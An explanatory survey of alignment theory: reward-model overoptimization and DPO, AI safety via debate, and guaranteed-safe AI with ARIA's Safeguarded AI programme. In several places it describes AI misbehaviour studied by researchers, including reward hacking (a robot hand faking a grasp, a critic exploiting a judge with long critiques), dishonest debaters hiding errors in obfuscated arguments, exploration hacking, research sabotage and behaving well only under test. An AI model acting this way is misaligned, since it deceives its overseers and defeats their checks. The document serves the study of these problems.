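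Random errors alone would not produce such a fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true reward. When the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected true reward. Gao and colleagues thought the fall was likely due mainly to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data, but they did not test this separately. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

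Runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at a given KL, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

More comparisons make the proxy better, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well. They also proved a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. No method can gain more than

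$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p=1$, having 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only 37%.

This theorem explains the early rise in true reward and a plateau once the comparisons provide no more information, but not the fall. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the true reward on average, but real reward models are evidently less accurate than that.

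### The KL formula for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL of best-of-$n$ sampling. They calculated it with a formula that many papers had used since 2020:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$, this gives $2.77-0.94=1.84$ nats. The formula comes from ranking every possible answer by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an answer from the starting model is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ answers then has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ over these best answers gives the formula.

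The derivation assumes that no two answers share a rank, which fails if the model can give the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the worse answer only if all 16 draws produce it, which has a probability of about 1 in 65,000. The true KL is then about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. As $n$ grows, the true KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, but the formula's value increases without limit.

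The formula's error is usually small for long answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula for $n=16$ is off by less than 0.0005 nats. The mistake was also fairly harmless because it overstated how far best-of-$n$ moves a model, so a developer using the formula to enforce a KL limit would have been too cautious. It could still mislead someone comparing methods, since it made best-of-$n$ look less efficient than it was. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and correcting the formula can only widen that difference.

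### Heavy-tailed errors

Can a KL penalty prevent a model from exploiting a faulty reward? Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the answer depends on how often the starting model's answers receive extreme rewards. A reward $X$ is heavy-tailed if, for every $s>0$,

$$e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)\to\infty\quad\text{as } x\to\infty$$

which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's measured reward is heavy-tailed, some other model has an average measured reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like.

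The construction raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers. Suppose $\Pr(X>t)=1/t^3$, and a new model gives answers with rewards above $t$ a total probability of $10/t$. The average reward rises by at least 10 for any large $t$, because a probability of $10/t$ multiplies rewards of more than $t$. The KL is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\ln\frac{10/t}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

This is about 0.16 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and about 0.0003 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If the probability instead falls exponentially, with $\Pr(X>t)=e^{-t}$, the same change requires about 10 nats at both thresholds.

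If the true value of the answers is light-tailed and only the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model with a KL near zero has almost the same average true value as the starting model, however high its measured reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such models exist, but not that training finds them. They also point out that a reward function with an upper limit rules the problem out.

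Kwa and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for light tails. If the true value and the errors are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal model's average true value grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that the true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 but occur only on answers with a true value between -1 and 1. Choosing answers with extreme measured rewards then selects mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value approaches zero in this case. It actually approaches one, because the selected answers gather at the top of the mediocre range, but their point stands because the average no longer grows without limit.

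They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were approximately normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Its rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have incurred a penalty of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was no use for exploiting the penalty. This is reasonable evidence about those two models, but a sample of thousands gives little information about one-in-a-billion answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

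The second theorem would rule out overoptimization if reward errors were light-tailed and independent of the answers' true quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF came before its theory, but Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO) from a theorem. It trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective and rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the ideal model:

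$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The remaining formula gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the language model itself. DPO adjusts the model to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing the average of

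$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding single-turn dialogues, and it was much simpler to run.

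The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose both start at 40%, and training reduces the preferred answer to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The loss falls, because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 20% to 78%.

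In practice, training a model on preferences can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained a chat version of Llama-3-8B on pairs of answers meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average probability of preferred answers also falls on test data.

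Earlier papers had attributed the effect to the initial fine-tuning or to interactions between many training examples. Razin and colleagues saw it when training on a single prompt with one-word answers, even without the initial fine-tuning, so neither factor is necessary. They traced it to the vectors that represent words inside the model. Training pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two vectors are similar, most of the preferred word's direction cancels, and what is left may point towards a word with a different or opposite meaning. The analysis simplifies the network by treating its internal states as freely adjustable, but it led to a practical test, in which removing the training pairs whose answers had the most similar representations prevented the fall in refusals.

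DPO's derivation also assumes that the language model can represent any probability distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed what can happen when it cannot. The paper's example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable number $\theta$. The model gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. It starts at $\theta=0$, with an average reward of 2.

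If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. With $\beta=2$ it ends close to $\theta=0.5$, where the best answer's probability has fallen from 33% to 19% and the average reward to 1.88. This is worse than no training, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Under the same conditions, full RLHF with the true reward could not reduce the average reward. A real language model has billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so the assumption is false there too. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra adjustable quantities, which did consistently better in their tests.

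*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single training step makes an answer more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance the current model implies.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), GPT-4 judged answers from models trained with DPO and similar methods. The models' win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to results from reinforcement learning.

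### The best reward for a given KL

How much reward could a perfect training method gain for a given KL? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, published an exact answer in May 2026. For the ideal model $\pi^*$, the gain in average reward is

$$\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\right]$$

In the earlier example with two answers and $\beta=1$, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The two divergences, 0.111 and 0.120, add up to the gain of 0.231.

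Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate this result when they say it disproves the earlier belief that reward grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. If the rewards are normally distributed, their formula gives a gain of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, the same as the KL part of Aouad and colleagues' limit, and it extends the rule to other distributions. The gain can also be written as a covariance under the starting model, so developers can estimate the limit before training from about a thousand sampled answers per prompt.

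The researchers compared three methods against this limit on two tasks, writing summaries and giving safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-$n$ came close to the limit at every KL they tested. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, stayed well below it, even though the researchers tried many settings and reported the best run. They left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model.

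If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The highest average possible at the same KL divergence from the original model, 1.84 nats, is 1.92. Best-of-16 therefore reaches 92% of the limit, which is why best-of-$n$ does so well. But the model has to write 16 answers for every one it returns, and about a thousand to reach 6 nats, whereas a model trained with PPO needs to write only one.

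A method that stays closer to the limit is not necessarily better. Gao and colleagues argued that KL is a poor way to compare optimization methods, because a model can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-$n$.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also analysed optimization against a faulty reward. If that reward scores an answer one point too high relative to another, the ideal trained model multiplies the answer's relative probability by an extra $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$, so a weak penalty makes small errors much more damaging. They proved that averaging several reward models reduces the loss, but only if the models' errors average out to zero, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

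### What the reward leaves out

All these theorems assume that some reward is the true one and describe how well a method does by that standard. They cover the gap between a proxy and the gold reward, but not the one between the gold reward and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their study. They mention a simulated robot hand from the 2017 work that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. The people comparing videos of the hand approved, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a method that reaches the theoretical limit will produce more confident wrong answers than PPO does.

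A small KL is not evidence of safety either. Suppose training raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. This adds less than 0.006 nats to the KL, compared with up to 1.84 nats for best-of-16. If the reward model fails to detect the danger, the change will not be noticeable in either the average reward or the KL. The theorems also do not establish how the trained model will behave on prompts unlike those used in training.

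People find it harder to judge which of two answers is better when the answers are longer and more technical, and collecting more such comparisons does not solve that problem. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers before a person decides.

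## Debate: an alignment method that began as a theorem

Unlike RLHF, which was in wide use before anyone analysed it, debate had a theorem before anyone tried it on language models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and each system learns to win. They hoped this would produce true answers even to questions that people cannot settle alone. Their central claim was that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that only experiments could show where that claim holds.

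### The debate game and its theorem

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point. A complete comparison would cover a huge branching tree of arguments and replies, but a debate follows a single branch, chosen by two opponents who both want to win.

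For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists treat this as a rough definition of feasible. The questions such a judge can answer alone form the class P. If one AI system supplies evidence for the judge to check, the range widens to NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each further round of replies can widen it again. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

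The proof is short because textbooks already show that any yes-or-no question $q$ in PSPACE can be written as

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1$$

where $H$ is a polynomial-time check. The formula describes a debate with $H$ as the judge. Alice can make a statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has an answer ($x_2$), and so on until the judge rules for her. She can force a win exactly when the answer to $q$ is yes.

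Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below $2^{100}$. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test one number for primality, although the range contains more than $10^{30}$ numbers.

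The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. It also assumes the judge never makes a mistake on the final question. Finally, it assumes both sides play as well as possible, but it does not show that training would produce such play. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

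### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano countered this by changing the rules, for example by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had continued, which exposed shifts in meaning.

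Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped a tactic they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. One way to do this is to keep adding subclaims that would probably be true if the answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, some are false, but each looks reasonable and together they support the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

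Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, all of them necessary and exactly one false. In each round, Alice splits the remaining steps in half and Bob chooses which half to dispute. With unlimited computing power, Bob reaches the false step in ten rounds. If he can't tell which half contains it, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is one in 1,024. He loses 99.9% of the debates even though he is right that the argument is flawed. The theorem did not rule this out, because it covers only debaters who can always find the error.

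Real debaters can know that an error exists without being able to find it. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored, but fast tests prove that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 has no factors below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which.

Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help. If Alice wins unless Bob finds an error, she can win with an obfuscated argument. If Bob only has to say there is probably an error, he can defeat any long argument, even a correct one. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play might be too hard to compute. The human experiments showed that people could exploit this in ordinary language, on ordinary questions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might be trustworthy only for arguments short enough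 to search at random, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many errors.

### Repairs and their assumptions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) made the first repair, which removed the need to search. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

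Human judgments vary, so a second version of the theorem treats them as random. It requires that if the probabilities of these judgments change slightly, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K$ times as much. The number of judgments needed grows with $K^2$. For a fixed $K$, this number is constant, but it can be large. With $K=1$ and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million human ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would probably need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

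The new assumption is that someone can write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is too long to write out. Debaters then have to explore the long version one branch at a time, which brings back the original problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol in which Bob can win without finding the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was, and the process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

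Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error in the same way one level down, he is off by about 0.01, so she gains little by hiding an error that she can't find herself.

The same tactic could defeat a correct argument, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$:

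$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means a robust argument. If a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho$ is 4. If a claim depends on 1,000 steps that must all be true, $\rho$ is 1,000. Long mathematical proofs are therefore poorly suited to this kind of debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with software such as Lean instead. If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat it when it is false, but Alice may also lose when it is true.

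The theorem has other limits. It covers the average over many questions, not each question. The proved upper bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs to know the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but gives no way to find it.

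The first version of the main theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim alone. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became coauthors. As with Adam, a revised theorem replaced the false one, but here there was no successful trained system to reassure anyone in the meantime.

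In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for each individual question. Not long before, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that a guarantee about the average was the best they could hope for. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either disputes one at random or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support her when the majority is against her, at least a quarter of those 66 claims are false, so a random choice finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 of 99, a single error could reverse the result, so she loses.

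If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 final claims. One debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, so about 300 debates, each using one human judgment, catch it with 99% probability. Honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. This should make training easier than in the 2025 protocol, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

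Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. For an argument with $d$ levels, Bob and the judge together must check on the order of $\rho^d$ final claims, which is a large share of them if every step is necessary. This confirms what Barnes and Christiano had suspected from watching people debate, at least if human judgment is a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the second debater with an interactive proof by one AI system. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the computation tolerates some wrong judgments or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern, which seems unlikely for people.

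### Experiments with language models

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Two agents tried to persuade a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later experiments with language models usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, or with a judge who answers alone.

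Debate has worked best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a story and quote from it to a judge who could not see it. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Judges were more accurate when each debater drafted several arguments and used the most persuasive one. But some of the gain from debate may come from the evidence in the quotations rather than from better reasoning about the arguments.

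Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested that possibility in 2024 with tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps on such tasks. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

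| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone: debater / judge | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

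*Results from Elasky and colleagues. The last column compares debate with consultancy, in percentage points.*

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. The experiment covered only five pairs of models, so this pattern is plausible but not established. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the theorems, a weak judge can settle a hard question because many rounds narrow it down, so this experiment supports using a critic but provides little evidence about the theorems.

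Results for human judges are more encouraging, though the gains are modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. They selected topics and participants so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve after consultancy. Random guessing would score 50%, so these judges would be unreliable supervisors even after debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

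AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the earlier COVID-19 study, AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people, so the difference between human and AI judges may depend on the task.

These experiments used finished models, whereas the original proposal was to train models through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model this way on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the solver trained alone against this judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, the same overoptimization that occurs in RLHF. Adding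 a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favored long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Honest play is the best strategy in the theorems because their judge cannot be fooled in this way.

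### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a case would need for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours at a time and sends out a research paper, then the company resets the data center. The agent learns through debate before and during this work.

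The sketch has four main claims: that training has reached nearly the best possible play, that a system playing that well is honest in all but a small share of cases, that its error rate stays low in use, and that errors this rare cannot cause a disaster. Each claim depends on further steps, and the support for them varies widely.

| Step | Support in the sketch | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Models of realistic size can play the game well | Proof for the chosen protocol | Theorem |
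| Training has settled down | Returns from more training are shrinking | Measurement |
| Training can find the best play | Proofs for much simpler games | Theorem about a different system |
| The models are not avoiding good strategies on purpose | No known method | Neither |
| A debate gives nearly the same answer as the full tree of arguments | Proof for the chosen protocol | Theorem |
| The full tree leads to true answers | Informal theoretical arguments | Neither |
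| Judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates and tests of simulated judges | Experiment |
| Small errors in subclaims rarely change the answer | Left blank | Neither |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continual retraining | Regret bound, if its assumptions hold |
| A few errors cannot add up to sabotage | Expert analysis and a calculation | Neither |

*Steps from Buhl and colleagues, simplified.*

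Much of the listed evidence did not exist when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch. They based it on prover-estimator debate before the theorem for that method was public, and they concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The theorems from 2025 and 2026 now prove that debate approximates the full tree, but only for stable arguments, and nobody has shown that most research questions have such arguments. The experiments with human judges are evidence against the step about systematic errors, at least for people judging outside their field.

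The most serious gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear finished even though better play was possible, and the theorems about the best play would not apply. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, such as keeping Alice fixed and training Bob further to see whether her reward falls, but none is an established method.

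The last step of the argument relies on low stakes. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, about ten will be bad, and the sketch assumes that these could be the ten most harmful actions available. The company must then show that sabotage would take many more than ten. It cannot show this if a single action can do great harm, and retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

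## Proposals for AI systems with a proof of safety

In debate, a person still has to judge the last step of the argument. Some researchers want a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that an AI system will not cause a specified kind of harm. Engineers have proved some narrow properties of neural networks and of some ordinary software, but nobody has built a general-purpose AI system with a proof that it is safe.

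### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of proposals they call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems, because testers can miss a dangerous failure, the world changes after testing, and a system might behave well only when it recognizes a test. A guaranteed safe system would have three extra components:

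- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the specification is that the water never rises above 100 cm. According to the world model, an open valve raises the level by at most 5 cm a minute and a closed one lets nothing in. Once a minute, a simple program reads the level and keeps the valve closed if it is above 95 cm. The proof is that a level of 95 cm or less can reach at most 100 cm a minute later, and a higher level cannot rise.

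This guarantee holds for any AI system, however badly trained, because the proof concerns only the program that can overrule the system. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an advantage, since nobody has to understand the AI system. But the guarantee fails if the valve sticks or rain falls into the tank, and even when it holds, the system can still let the tank run dry.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component. Their scale for world models runs from no model, through simulators that a network learns from data, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Their scale for verifiers has 11 levels, from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read, and only the top three give strong guarantees. The formal definition is looser than the name suggests because it also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", an estimate of the risk that becomes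 correct with unlimited computation but may be wrong at any point before that.

### World models and specifications

The tank is easy to model, but a world model for a chatbot would have to predict what people do with its advice. Critics object that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from observation, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on.

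Proponents also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated plan to escape human control only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so the most dangerous systems could exist only if good world models are possible. This is plausible, but it does not show that people could understand or audit those models. Also, a dangerous system has to predict only the effects of its own plan, while a verifier has to cover every way harm could happen.

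Nobody can predict human behavior exactly, so these proposals call for listing a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This works for a self-driving car, which must allow for careless pedestrians, but less well for a chatbot. Someone could misuse almost any advice, so very little of it could be proven safe for every possible user.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge them, which is useful, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

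Writing the specification may be harder still. "Harm" is vague, and a capable system could overoptimize a measurable substitute for it, as happens with reward models. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. They add that a rule for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, although they cannot define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. A proof for the car would still need a limit on how often the camera system misses pedestrians, and for now that limit has to come from testing.

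Two of their examples show how much depends on the choice of specification. The first, which they consider feasible soon, is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It needs a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for matching them. The second, more ambitious example is an AI system that rejects any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or toxic chemical. It needs a mathematical model of how molecular structure causes disease, and biologists don't have a complete one.

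### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the main public funder of this work. When ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, it planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted quantitative guarantees of the kind people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

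In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialized AI for this purpose, for which it had set aside £18 million. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gave a further reason for changing course in a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*. She judged that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and would end in late 2027.

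ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million in total. According to the programme's page as of December 2026, ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. Other teams are developing the mathematical languages in which people and AI agents would write world models. ARIA intends this theoretical work to produce a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages.

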